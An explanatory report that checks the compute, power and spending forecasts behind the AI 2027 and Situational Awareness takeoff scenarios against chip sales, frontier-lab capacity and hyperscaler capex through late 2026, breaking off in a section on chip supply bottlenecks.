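# Whether AI compute and investment keep growing through 2028, and what that would show about fast-takeoff scenarios

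## What do fast-takeoff scenarios assume about compute and spending?

A fast takeoff is a hypothetical period of months or a few years in which AI goes from being able to automate AI research to far exceeding human ability. Forecasters who expect one usually envision a feedback loop called an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems find better ways to build AI, the better systems do the same work faster, and progress keeps speeding up. Researchers disagree about whether progress would actually keep accelerating this way. When the loop could start depends partly on how many chips factories produce and how much companies will spend on data centers.

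AI progress has three main inputs: compute, software progress and research labor. Compute is the computing power developers use to train models, run experiments and serve customers. It can be measured as a stock, the chips installed at a given moment, or as a flow, the arithmetic operations those chips perform in a year. Training compute is the total number of operations (FLOP) used to train one model. Software progress means better algorithms and training methods, which produce more capable models with the same compute. Research labor is the work of finding those improvements, done by people and, increasingly, by AI systems that help them.

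Forecasters often combine compute and software efficiency into one quantity, called effective compute. If a developer trains a model with four times as many operations as its predecessor, using methods that need only a third as many operations for the same result, effective compute rises twelvefold. Labor and compute also depend on each other. AI research relies largely on experiments, so even a thousand tireless researchers would spend most of their time waiting if they shared too few chips.

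In fast-takeoff scenarios, spending matters because it buys compute. Capital spending (capex) is money spent on long-lived assets, which for AI means chips, buildings and power equipment. The biggest spenders are the hyperscalers, the largest cloud and data center owners, chiefly Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta. Much of the capacity they build is used by frontier labs, the developers of the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

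### The scenario and its dates

The best-known fast-takeoff scenario is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), from a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. *AI 2027* follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain from mid-2025 onward. AI automates OpenBrain's coding early in 2027, then the rest of its research, and by December the company has superintelligence, AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. Kokotajlo and his colleagues later stressed that 2027 was their single most likely year when they published the scenario, and that their median dates were somewhat later.

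*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, starts from a "superhuman coder" in March 2027 and gives a median of about one year from there to superintelligence. The 80% range for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to some time after 2100. The estimate assumes that training compute does not increase along the way. It describes a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI systems keep improving their own algorithms while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. Kokotajlo and Lifland focus on software because a lab can use a better algorithm almost at once, whereas a better chip design takes a long time to reach mass production.

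The supply of chips still matters, because the superhuman coder has to exist first and its definition already includes a lot of hardware. Kokotajlo and Lifland require that a company be able to run, on 5% of its compute, thirty times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, each finishing coding tasks thirty times as fast as the company's best coder. Progress toward that point also depends on compute. According to the scenario's text, which Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, about half of current AI progress comes from better algorithms and the rest from more compute. The scenario's story for 2025 and 2026 is also based largely on straight-line extrapolation of trends, including growth in compute.

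So the scenario needs fast growth in compute before the takeoff and, in theory, little or none during it. The takeoff's date therefore matters, and it has moved later. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimated that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. If that pace held, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. However, the group expects growth in training compute and human labor to slow, and its model gave mid-2028 to mid-2030 after accounting for this. The AI Futures Project's newer scenario, *AI 2040*, is more a recommendation than a prediction, but it gives 2030 as the date superintelligence would have arrived without government action.

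In *AI 2027*, the takeoff ends before 2028. A takeoff between 2028 and 2030 would need the compute build-out to continue for longer, through years when the forecasters expected it to slow. A slowdown might only delay the takeoff, but it might also affect whether the takeoff is fast. In some simulations in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), AI goes from fully automating research to superintelligence within months. In others, the explosion stalls and AI stops advancing until more compute becomes available.

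### The compute forecast behind AI 2027

The numbers come from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), another of the scenario's supplements. *Compute Forecast* projects the world's supply of AI chips through December 2027, divides it among companies, and then divides one leading company's share among its uses. Romeo Dean was a Harvard student and a part-time member of the team. The forecast has to support two predictions that the AI Futures Project states on its *Research* page: models trained with a thousand times the compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and hundreds of thousands of AI research assistants working inside one company by 2027.

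Dean counts chips in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the processing performance of one Nvidia H100, the standard high-end AI chip of 2023 and 2024, so a chip that calculates two and a half times as fast counts as 2.5 H100e. He leaves out chips less than about a quarter as efficient as an H100. The unit works well for training but less well for running finished models, where memory speed often matters more than calculation speed, so Dean uses memory bandwidth for that part of his analysis.

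He puts the world stock at 10 million H100e in March 2025 and projects 100 million by December 2027, which is growth of about 2.25x a year. That rate is the product of a 1.35x yearly improvement in chip efficiency (performance per unit area of silicon) and 1.65x yearly growth in chip production (the area of silicon that goes into AI chips).

Dean projects chip efficiency by extending a historical trend measured by the research group Epoch AI, and he checks the result against Nvidia's plans. He expected Nvidia's Rubin chip, the standard in 2027, to deliver six times the performance of an H100 from about 2.4 times the area. Performance per unit of area would therefore rise 2.5 times in three years, consistent with growth of 1.35x a year.

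Dean identified two production bottlenecks in the supply chain. One was advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into a single unit and was mostly done by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. The other was high-bandwidth memory, the fast and expensive memory that AI chips need, for which the South Korean company SK Hynix was the main supplier. Production capacity for both grew about 2.5x in 2024, and the companies' own plans and forecasts implied growth of about 1.6x a year after that. Dean guessed that capacity would instead grow 2x a year, then divided by 1.2 because each new generation is harder to make. The two adjustments nearly cancel out, so his estimate of 1.65x is very close to the companies' figure.

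These are his projections for the whole world:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips produced during the year (H100e) | 11M | 25M | 60M |
| World stock at the end of the year (H100e) | 18M | 40M | 100M |
| Spending on AI data centers during the year | $400B | $600B | $1T |
| Power that AI data centers require | 15 GW | 29 GW | 62 GW |

A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Dean places about 50 of the 62 GW in the United States, which would use around 3.5% of the country's generating capacity.

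In the table, the stock of compute rises more than fivefold between 2025 and 2027 and the power requirement fourfold, while annual spending rises only two and a half times. Most of the difference comes from price-performance, the computing power a dollar of chip spending buys. Dean projects that the cost of one H100e, including its share of servers and networking, will fall from $25,000 in 2025 to $15,000 in 2027. The power each H100e needs also falls, from 750 to 550 watts. Compute can therefore more than double in a year when spending rises by only 60%. People who argue about whether the boom is slowing often wrongly treat growth in dollars, chips and gigawatts as interchangeable.

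The table also puts most of the tenfold increase in 2027, when factories would make 60 million of the 100 million H100e in place at the end of the year. If they made no more in 2027 than in 2026, the stock would reach 65 million, growing by about 1.6x during the year instead of the 2.5x Dean forecasts. Even if the first two years of the forecast came true almost exactly, most of the increase would still be undecided. At the start of 2026, the AI Futures Project judged compute growth ["mostly on pace"], with a possible exception for the largest single training run.

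### Slower growth after 2027

According to Dean, AI chips used at most 3% of TSMC's capacity on its two most advanced production lines in 2023, so AI could grow for years by taking a bigger share of existing factories' output. He calculates that even if AI chip production doubled every year, it would need no more than about 40% of that capacity by 2027. After that, spare capacity begins to run out, because TSMC was adding only about 15% a year. Beyond 2027, Dean expects limits on the supply of silicon wafers, the discs from which manufacturers cut chips, to slow the growth of chip production from 1.65x to around 1.25x a year.

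The forecast behind *AI 2027*, the best-known fast scenario, includes this large drop. A slowdown in chip production in 2028 would therefore not mean that *AI 2027* got compute wrong.

The drop is smaller when measured in H100e, because efficiency also improves. If production grows 1.25x a year and efficiency 1.35x, output in H100e grows about 1.7x a year. If this lower rate applied from January 2028, factories would make roughly 100 million H100e that year, and the world stock would double again, to about 200 million. The stock's growth would slow toward 1.7x a year only gradually.

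Europe 2031's later *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's place in AI, builds on Dean's numbers and on newer work by the AI Futures Project that was still unpublished at the time. It projects that annual growth in world AI compute will fall from 3.4x in the past to around 2.2x now and 1.25x by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of EUV lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. This is a much sharper slowdown than Dean's, because Europe 2031 applies the 1.25x figure to the total capacity of the world's AI data centers in gigawatts, while Dean applies it to chip production before any efficiency gains.

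### One company's share

A takeoff in the style of *AI 2027* happens inside a single company, so it depends on that company's share of world compute as well as on the world total. Dean expects the leading AI company's share to grow about 1.5x a year, from around 5% at the end of 2024 to as much as 20% at the end of 2027. With the world stock growing 2.25x a year, the company's compute would grow 3.4x a year, or about fortyfold over three years. It would rise from roughly half a million H100e to between 15 and 20 million, drawing about 10 GW.

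Dean uses OpenAI as his example of a leader and assumes that Microsoft builds aggressively for it, while Amazon does the same for Anthropic. The leaders' extra share of compute comes at the expense of smaller American cloud companies and most of the rest of the world. He also assumes that Google and Meta shift nearly all their AI chips to AI development. In 2024, they used about 30% of those chips to develop general AI and most of the others to run recommendation systems.

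This part of the growth cannot last, whatever happens to chip factories or credit markets. A company that held 20% of the world's AI compute and kept increasing its share 1.5x a year would hold all of it within four years, so the leading lab's growth must slow somewhat after 2027. The direction of Dean's assumption looks right so far. Epoch AI finds that labs are growing their compute faster than the industry as a whole, and reports that OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is in the "low double-digit" gigawatts.

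### Which numbers depend on the story

Dean calls the sections on chip production and on the division of chips among companies "relatively informed and independent" of the scenario. He calls the sections on how the leading company uses its compute, how many AI researchers it runs, and what it earns and spends "far more conditional" on the rapid progress the scenario describes. Europe 2031 also treats the compute forecast as separable from the predictions about AI progress.

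That is nearly right for chip production, except that Dean assumes AI helps design specialized chips in 2027. This raises average chip efficiency that year to 2.4 times that of the H100, instead of the 2.2 times that the trend alone would give. Without that help, the world would end 2027 with about 95 million H100e instead of 100 million, which is not an important difference.

The division of chips among companies is less independent than the label suggests, because it depends partly on how useful the models are. Dean attributes the leaders' growing share to demand for their models, and he projects that the leading company's revenue will reach an annual rate of $50 billion by the end of 2026. That income helps the company start building its own data centers, which cost about $90 billion. If the models were less useful than he supposes, the company would not have the money, and either someone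 else would have the chips or no one would.

The openly conditional sections depend on the leading company's revenue growing from $14 billion in 2025 to $45 billion in 2026 and $140 billion in 2027, while its annual compute spending rises from $16 billion to $40 billion to $100 billion. To reach that revenue, the company has to sell what Dean calls a "drop-in remote worker", an AI agent that a firm can take on much as it would an employee. The forecasting company FutureSearch, which studied the revenue question for the project, found that growing from $1 billion to $100 billion in four years would be the fastest such growth ever, though it would fit a trend of each record-holder growing faster than the last.

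In Dean's projection, the company's use of compute shifts just as sharply, from serving customers toward R&D, which covers experiments, automated researchers and training. The share that serves customers falls from 28% in 2026 to 13% in the last quarter of 2027, while the share for experiments rises from 6% to 35%. Because the company's total compute is also growing, its compute for experiments rises about fivefold within 2027, from around 1 million H100e in the first quarter to more than 5 million in the last.

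Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate the length of the takeoff assuming a fixed amount of hardware, but in the scenario the chips available for research multiply during the takeoff. Training compute is closer to their assumption. The company's biggest run, for a model called Agent-2, ends in March 2027 at 2×10^28 FLOP, a thousand times the compute used for GPT-4. Later models continue from it, each adding about half as much compute. If the stock of chips stopped growing in early 2027, that would fit the takeoff calculation but not the scenario.

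Eli Lifland, another co-author, said in episode *50* (2026) of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, that the compute forecast was largely finished early and went straight into the scenario. He said that adjusting its numbers "a bit" would generally not change the story much, but that moving the takeoff by a year would have meant rewriting a large part of the text. His remark covers only small corrections, so it gives no reason to think the story would still be plausible if compute stopped growing in 2026.

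### Aschenbrenner's trillion-dollar clusters

*Situational Awareness*, a series of essays Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, relied on a build-out of this size before *AI 2027* did. Aschenbrenner, who had also worked at OpenAI, argued that this decade would be decisive. The chapter on industry, *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, covers the money, electricity and chips the build-out would need.

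His method is simpler than Dean's. He starts with the cluster that trained GPT-4, a set of linked chips with about 10,000 H100e of computing power, and assumes the largest cluster grows by half an order of magnitude, or roughly 3x, a year. He assumes total AI investment grows more slowly, at about 2x a year. He calls the results rough, back-of-the-envelope calculations.

| | Largest training cluster (H100e) | Cost of that cluster | Power of that cluster | World AI investment in the year |
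|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100,000 | billions | 0.1 GW | $150B |
| 2026 | 1M | tens of billions | 1 GW | $500B |
| 2028 | 10M | hundreds of billions | 10 GW | $2T |
| 2030 | 100M | over $1T | 100 GW | $8T |

The 100 GW cluster in the last row, running all year, would use more than a fifth of the electricity the United States produces. Aschenbrenner thought power was probably the biggest constraint on supply, ahead of chips, and that American natural gas could meet the need. He estimated that fueling 100 GW would take about 1,200 new wells, which forty drilling rigs could complete in less than a year, and that the power plants would cost around $100 billion. He blamed the remaining obstacles on permitting rules and climate commitments.

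He expected AI investment to reach $1 trillion a year by 2027, about 3% of American GDP, and supported this forecast with historical precedents. The Manhattan and Apollo programs each peaked at around 0.4% of GDP, but private investment in British railways over the 1840s totaled about 40% of one year's GDP. He also extrapolated from OpenAI's revenue, which was doubling every six months, and projected that a large technology company would have $100 billion in annual AI revenue by mid-2026.

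Aschenbrenner thought it "pretty likely" that a cluster costing about $100 billion, or less, would be enough for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the cognitive work people do. The trillion-dollar cluster in his scenario was for superintelligence, or for AGI if it proved harder to build than he expected. By his account, then, investment could stop well short of a trillion-dollar cluster without ruling out AGI.

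The two forecasts are more similar through 2028 than their reputations suggest. Aschenbrenner forecasts $500 billion of investment in 2026 and Dean $600 billion, and both forecast about $1 trillion in 2027. Aschenbrenner expects the world to ship around 100 million H100e in 2028, and Dean's numbers imply the same if production growth slows to 1.25x that January. The forecasts diverge after that. Aschenbrenner expects annual investment to quadruple between 2028 and 2030 and AI chips to use four times TSMC's entire leading-edge output of 2024. He admits that TSMC would have to expand at least twice as fast as it had been and that it showed little sign of wanting to. At Dean's lower rate, yearly output of AI compute would grow a little less than threefold over the same two years.

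Dean and Aschenbrenner agree mainly on what limits compute growth. Both expect a dollar to buy about 35% to 40% more compute each year. They also expect compute to become concentrated among a few developers, so that the leading developer's supply grows faster than the world's. Both expect the binding constraint to be physical, with Dean pointing to packaging and memory and Aschenbrenner to power. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that willingness to spend did not even seem to be limiting the largest clusters.

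Neither Dean nor Aschenbrenner models the financing. Dean seems to derive his spending figures from his chip figures, multiplying the number of H100e by a price and adding the cost of the buildings. He does not ask who would lend the trillion dollars or on what terms. Aschenbrenner comes closer. He calls the boom "investment-led", with companies ordering the next round of chips before the last has paid for itself, and says spending will keep climbing if each round keeps bringing in returns.

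## Has the build-out kept pace with those assumptions?

Worldwide, the build-out has kept pace. The stock of AI compute at the end of 2025 was close to Dean's forecast, growth in 2026 has probably been faster than he forecast, and the largest cloud companies are spending more than he expected. However, the largest single training run seems to be well behind, although developers now publish so little about training that outsiders cannot be sure.

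The table compares the *AI 2027* figures with the closest measurement, plan or projection as of December 2026. An asterisk marks a number calculated from published figures by simple arithmetic.

| | *AI 2027* forecast | Measurement, plan or projection | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18M H100e | 20M sold, 12M to 16M running | Yes |
| World stock, end of 2026 | 40M H100e | About 50M sold* | Yes, but extrapolated |
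| World stock, end of 2027 | 100M H100e | None yet | – |
| Power for all AI chips, end of 2025 | 15 GW | About 30 GW | No, different watts per chip |
| Power for all AI chips, end of 2026 and 2027 | 29 GW, then 62 GW | None yet | – |
| Spending on AI data centers, 2025 | $400B | About $425B* by four hyperscalers | Loosely: all their capex, but only four companies |
| Spending on AI data centers, 2026 | $600B | $720B to $740B, guidance from the same four | Loosely, as above |
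| Spending on AI data centers, 2027 | $1T | Over $1T | Loosely, and only a projection |
| Leading lab's compute, end of 2025 | About 1.6M H100e* | 1.7M H100e (OpenAI) | Yes |
| Leading lab's compute, average for 2026 | 4M H100e | About 4M H100e* (OpenAI) | Yes, if outside forecasts hold |
| Leading lab's compute, end of 2027 | 15M to 20M H100e, about 10 GW | "Low double-digit" GW (OpenAI) | In gigawatts, and only a plan |
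| Leading lab's compute spending, 2025 and 2026 | $16B, then $40B | $16B, then $50B planned (OpenAI) | Yes |
| Largest training run by early 2026 | 4×10^27 FLOP | Perhaps 3×10^26 FLOP | Weakly |

### Counting the chips

Chip companies rarely disclose how many AI chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates most sales from revenue. For Nvidia, the largest seller, Epoch takes quarterly revenue from computing products, splits it among chip models using remarks from earnings calls, and divides each part by an estimated price. For Google's own chips (TPUs), it starts from what Google pays Broadcom, the company that arranges their manufacture. For Amazon's chips, it relies mainly on a sales figure Amazon disclosed.

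Figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provide a check on the model. He said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100's generation) and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips outside China. The model gives 4.3 million and 2.5 million. A Blackwell chip counts for about 2.5 H100e, so the model may undercount Nvidia's sales by a little under 1 million H100e, out of more than 13 million sold by the end of the year. Other estimates are less certain. Most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* run from about two-thirds of the central figure to 1.5 times it.

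Companies had sold about 20 million H100e in total by the end of 2025. Epoch AI and Dean define the unit almost identically, so this figure is comparable to his 18 million. But some of the chips sold had not yet been installed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100e were in operation if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it said it was installing chips "within weeks", which favors the higher estimate.

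The stock also grew faster in 2025 than Dean forecast. It tripled, so it must have begun the year at just under 7 million H100e and gained about 13 million. Dean expected it to grow 2.1x, from 8.5 million, with 11 million H100e of new chips. Epoch AI's count leaves out some older chips, which may partly explain its lower starting point.

### Why the stock and the additions grow at different rates

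Epoch AI reports that total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3x a year since 2022. But the capacity of the new chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023.

The first rate measures growth in the total stock of chips, and the second measures growth in annual additions to it. The stock's growth factor is 1 plus the ratio of chips added that year to the stock at the start of the year. For 2025 that is 1 + 13/6.7, or about 3. After sales surged in 2023, each year's new chips far exceeded the existing stock, so the stock grew faster than the additions. If additions keep growing 2.5x a year, companies will sell about 33 million H100e in 2026 and the stock will reach about 53 million, growth of 2.6x. The stock's growth rate will then settle toward 2.5x. Its slowdown in 2026 is therefore mostly a delayed effect of the end of the 2023 surge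 and doesn't imply a new shortage.

This arithmetic fits the latest data. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts annual growth in compute capacity at 2.6x. At that rate, the world would end 2026 with about 50 million H100e, compared with a forecast of 40 million, but the error ranges are wide enough that the true figure could be at or below the forecast.

If the estimate is about right, the forecast for the end of 2027 has become easier to meet. Reaching 100 million H100e would take about 47 million more, or about 1.4 times the output of 2026, while Dean forecast that output would grow 2.4x in 2027. Growth in chip production could therefore be much slower than he forecast, and the world would still have as much compute as *AI 2027* assumed.

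Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had begun shipping its Rubin chips but had not yet booked any revenue from them in the quarter that ended in July 2026. By contrast, Epoch AI finds that Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs doubled between the second and third quarters to 2 million H100e, as much as Dean estimated the whole world produced in 2023.

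### Why the power figures disagree

Power seems to be a year ahead of Dean's forecast. He predicted 15 GW at the end of 2025 and 29 GW a year later, but Epoch AI calculates that the chips sold through 2025 would need about 30 GW, close to the peak demand of New York State. Europe 2031 also uses about 30 GW for the start of 2026. This does not mean the world had twice the compute Dean expected.

Most of the gap comes from the amount of power per H100e. The forecast allows about 0.8 kilowatts for each H100e in the 2025 stock, while 30 GW for 20 million H100e is 1.5 kilowatts each. Dean assumed that an H100 needs 1 kilowatt of data center power at its peak. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts the same chip's share of IT power, which covers servers and networking but not cooling, at about 1.45 kilowatts. OpenAI's numbers also support a figure above Dean's. The company had 1.9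 GW at the end of 2025, and an estimate based on its cloud bills gives it about 1.6 million H100e, or nearly 1.2 kilowatts of IT power for each.

The 30 GW figure is also somewhat high. Epoch AI multiplies each chip's rated maximum power by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and other overheads, a ratio it takes from one type of Blackwell server and applies to every chip. In its sales database, Epoch describes total data center power as roughly twice the chips' rating, which would give 24 GW. If a fifth of the chips were not yet running, the figure would fall to about 19 GW. Reaching 15 GW would also require a six-month installation lag, and then only 12 million H100e would be running instead of Dean's 18 million. All of these figures are for every chip running at full power at once, so actual electricity use is lower.

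Dean therefore came close on chips but underestimated the electricity they need. His error is smaller for newer hardware. He allowed 1,700 watts for a Blackwell chip, while Epoch AI uses about 2,090 watts of IT power for the common GB200 version. Even that error would raise the power needed for 100 million H100e from 62 GW to about 76 GW, so a power shortage would stop the build-out at fewer chips than his table suggests.

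### The frontier labs

OpenAI is the only frontier lab that has disclosed its power capacity over time. It had 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these figures to about 103,000, 386,000 and 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million for the last. The conversion assumes that OpenAI's mix of chips resembles Nvidia's sales. Dean's shares and totals imply about 1.6 million H100e for late 2025. He forecast that OpenAI would spend $16 billion on compute that year, close to the $16.3 billion it reportedly spent.

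Anthropic's capacity is harder to estimate. The usual figure, 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, comes from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its own investors, and a rival has reasons to distort such a number. Epoch AI gives a range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW and a median estimate of 1.19 million H100e. Spending data suggest a lower capacity. Anthropic reportedly paid $6.8 billion for cloud compute in 2025, about 42% of what OpenAI paid, although its power capacity in the memo is about three quarters of OpenAI's. Anthropic's capacity may have grown mostly late in the year, and it also uses many of Amazon's and Google's cheaper chips, so its spending could be low relative to its capacity.

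Both companies have grown quickly since. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure from July to September 2026, and its compute spending is growing about 4x a year, compared with 3x for OpenAI. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data center with about 300,000 H100 equivalents that Elon Musk's xAI had built for itself, and part of Colossus 2, a larger data center nearby.

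OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, more than the $40 billion Dean forecast. Outside forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 GW each by the end of the year. Epoch AI thinks this would mean another fourfold increase in H100e, because newer chips do more per watt. OpenAI would then have about 7 million H100e at the end of 2026 and would have averaged about 4 million over the year, as in the forecast. OpenAI's plan for 2027 is "low double-digit" gigawatts, which Epoch AI illustrates with 12 GW. Reaching that would require power to grow 2.5x a year. At the GB200's efficiency, 12 GW would run about 14.5 million H100e, and more with Rubin chips, so the plan is consistent with Dean's 15 to 20 million. OpenAI may not be able to carry it out, because the leading labs cannot keep taking a larger share of the world's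 compute indefinitely.

Dean expected the leading company to spend about 30% of its compute on serving customers in 2025, but Epoch AI finds that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between customers and R&D. That left about a quarter less for R&D than he projected. Epoch AI also finds that the customers' share has risen since 2024, while the scenario depends on that share falling to 13% by the end of 2027. An automated research effort would run on the R&D portion, so on this point *AI 2027* is further from reality than the totals suggest.

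### The largest training run

In Dean's forecast, the leading company finishes a training run of 10^27 FLOP in May 2025, one of 4×10^27 in February 2026, and one of 2×10^28, a thousand times the compute of GPT-4, in March 2027. In its February 2026 grading, the AI Futures Project estimated that no leading company had done a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025.

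That run's size is uncertain. Dean estimated that OpenAI's largest pre-training run of 2024 used about 3×10^26 FLOP, the equivalent of running 100,000 H100s for four months. If this was GPT-4.5, and no run had used much more compute by February 2026, the largest run at that point was less than a tenth of the forecast size.

The evidence behind this conclusion is thin. The compute of the largest known runs had been growing 4x to 5x a year, but Epoch AI has only limited data on closed models after early 2025. The AI Futures Project says its uncertainty is extremely wide and that it cannot rule out a larger run. It has also become less clear what counts as a "run". Dean's totals combine pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, with post-training, which includes long practice on automatically scored tasks. He expected post-training to take 60% of training compute in 2026.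 A developer can use a great deal of compute post-training an older base model without starting a run that outsiders would recognize as a record.

A lack of chips does not explain the shortfall. If chips achieve 30% of their peak speed, as Dean assumes, a run of 4×10^27 FLOP would have taken a little under half of OpenAI's total compute for 2025. That would have been a heavy but possible commitment. OpenAI apparently preferred to use the compute for customers and other research.

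The record for IT power at a single data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, reaching about 950 megawatts at Colossus 2 in June 2026. The record for computing capacity has doubled faster, every seven months, again because each new generation of chips does more per watt. Aschenbrenner's forecast for 2026, a cluster of 1 million H100e drawing 1 gigawatt, was almost exactly right. At the GB200's efficiency, Colossus 2 would have about 1.1 million H100e.

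His forecast for 2028 looks much less likely. He expected a 10 GW cluster, but the largest site that Epoch AI projects for that year is Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, at about 2.3 GW in May. From Colossus 2 to Fairwater, power would double in about 18 months instead of ten. The largest site of late 2028 may be missing from Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, which covers an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, or may not have been started, since the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Developers can also spread one run over several sites, as Dean expected OpenAI to do. They would have to for his 2×10^28 run, which would occupy about 1.9 million H100e for a year.

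### Capital spending

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capex in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a quarterly tally of their results. Their full-year guidance totals $720 to $740 billion, up from a little over $640 billion in January. These four companies alone expect to spend more than Dean forecast for AI data centers worldwide.

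Budgets also rose during 2025. Early that year, the same four companies had announced budgets totaling about $320 billion. By Fitzgerald's count, they spent about $250 billion in 2024, and hyperscaler capex grew by about 70% in 2025, which puts the actual 2025 total near $425 billion.

The October guidance was slightly lower than July's because Microsoft cut its figure by $5 billion after delays in capacity it was due to get from other companies. The guidance leaves only $205 to $225 billion for the fourth quarter, about the same as the third, though the comparison is rough because Amazon's quarterly figure includes finance leases and its guidance covers only cash. Nothing the companies said suggested a pause. Amazon said on its earnings call that it expected to "spend meaningfully more in 2027", and Google expected its capex to "increase significantly", although both had negative free cash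 flow in the quarter.

Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion in 2027 is likely, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects more than that. Epoch AI's projection for the first quarter of 2026 was accurate to within 1%, though it was made only one quarter ahead. The market research firm TrendForce forecasts more than $1.5 trillion for nine cloud companies. Aschenbrenner's forecast of $1 trillion a year by 2027 seemed extravagant in 2024 but is now an ordinary one.

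These spending figures are only a rough guide to compute. Only $51 billion of the $79 billion that Amazon spent in the third quarter went to its cloud division, and about 35% of Google's infrastructure spending went to data centers, which it expects to use for seven to 40 years. Even the money spent on chips buys different amounts of compute at different companies. Dean estimates that in 2024 Microsoft paid $39,000 for each H100e it added, while Google paid about $22,000 because it designs its own chips.

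Memory costs widen the gap between spending and compute. Nvidia's H200 has the same processing performance as the H100 but 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, and Epoch AI estimates that the extra memory would add about $4,000 to its price. A company that buys H200s instead of H100s therefore spends more per chip without gaining any H100e. Spending also rises without adding H100e when suppliers raise their prices for memory or servers.

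Higher memory and server prices can greatly slow growth in compute without changing the spending figures. AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so an 84% increase in chip spending would normally buy about 2.4 times as much compute. If more expensive memory and servers canceled that improvement, the same increase would buy 1.84 times as much. If they raised the price of an H100e by 20%, it would buy only about 1.5 times as much.

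Labs that rent their compute are already paying higher prices. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30% that year. At those prices, OpenAI's tripled budget buys only 2.3 times as many hours on the same chips, although newer chips make up some of the difference.

Extra memory doesn't add to the H100e count, but it is still useful because running AI agents depends heavily on fast memory. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6x in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6x. The growth in agent capacity may matter more for a scenario that needs hundreds of thousands of AI researchers working at once.

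### How the forecasters graded themselves

The AI Futures Project estimated how fast each measure had moved relative to the scenario and put overall progress in 2025 at 65% of the scenario's pace. Compute was mostly on pace and revenue was slightly ahead. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, against a forecast of $18 billion. Benchmark scores and AI's contribution to software research lagged, which lowered the average. In July 2026 the group said that, based on a preliminary look at newer data, the figure was closer to 75%.

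Lifland and Kokotajlo, who did the grading, also co-wrote the scenario, but Epoch AI's separate data support their assessment of compute. The world therefore had about as much compute as *AI 2027* assumed, but made less progress than it predicted. Dean's colleagues may have expected too much progress from a given amount of compute. Or progress may depend less on the world total than on how much compute a lab puts into R&D and its largest models, where OpenAI fell short of the forecast. The published data are too sparse to distinguish between these explanations. In either case, a worldwide chip shortage does not explain why progress in 2025 fell short of the scenario.

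The group is less confident about the years ahead. Its 2025 forecast was that world AI compute would reach 435 GW by 2030. Europe 2031 reports that the group's next forecast will show somewhat slower growth. The paper's own projection is lower, at only about 370 GW by 2031.

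## Can chip production grow fast enough through 2028?

Chip production can probably grow fast enough through 2028, though 2028 looks much tighter than 2027. Factories need to make about 47 million H100e in 2027 for the world to reach the stock that *AI 2027* assumed, and Dean's figures imply about 100 million more in 2028. A shortage of memory and factory space limits output now. By 2028 or 2029 the limit may be extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes.

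Dylan Patel gives the most detailed public account of these limits in a March 2026 interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*. Patel runs SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chip factories and data centers and sells the data. ASML has expanded its plans since then, so some of his numbers are already too low.

### The supply chain

Machines in a factory called a fab build circuits on a silicon wafer layer by layer. A lithography machine prints each layer's pattern by shining light through a stencil. TSMC's 3-nanometer process, which Nvidia's Rubin chips use, needs about 70 rounds of lithography, about 20 of which use EUV light. Memory companies make high-bandwidth memory in their own fabs by stacking layers of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. The last stage is advanced packaging.

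| Stage | Situation in 2026 | Expected in 2027 and 2028 | Time to add more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced wafers (TSMC) | Sold out | One more fab in Arizona in 2027, one more in Taiwan in 2028 | Two to three years |
| Advanced packaging (mostly TSMC) | Sold out | More plants, number not given separately | Less than for a fab |
| High-bandwidth memory | Short, with steep price rises | New fabs from late 2027 | About two years |
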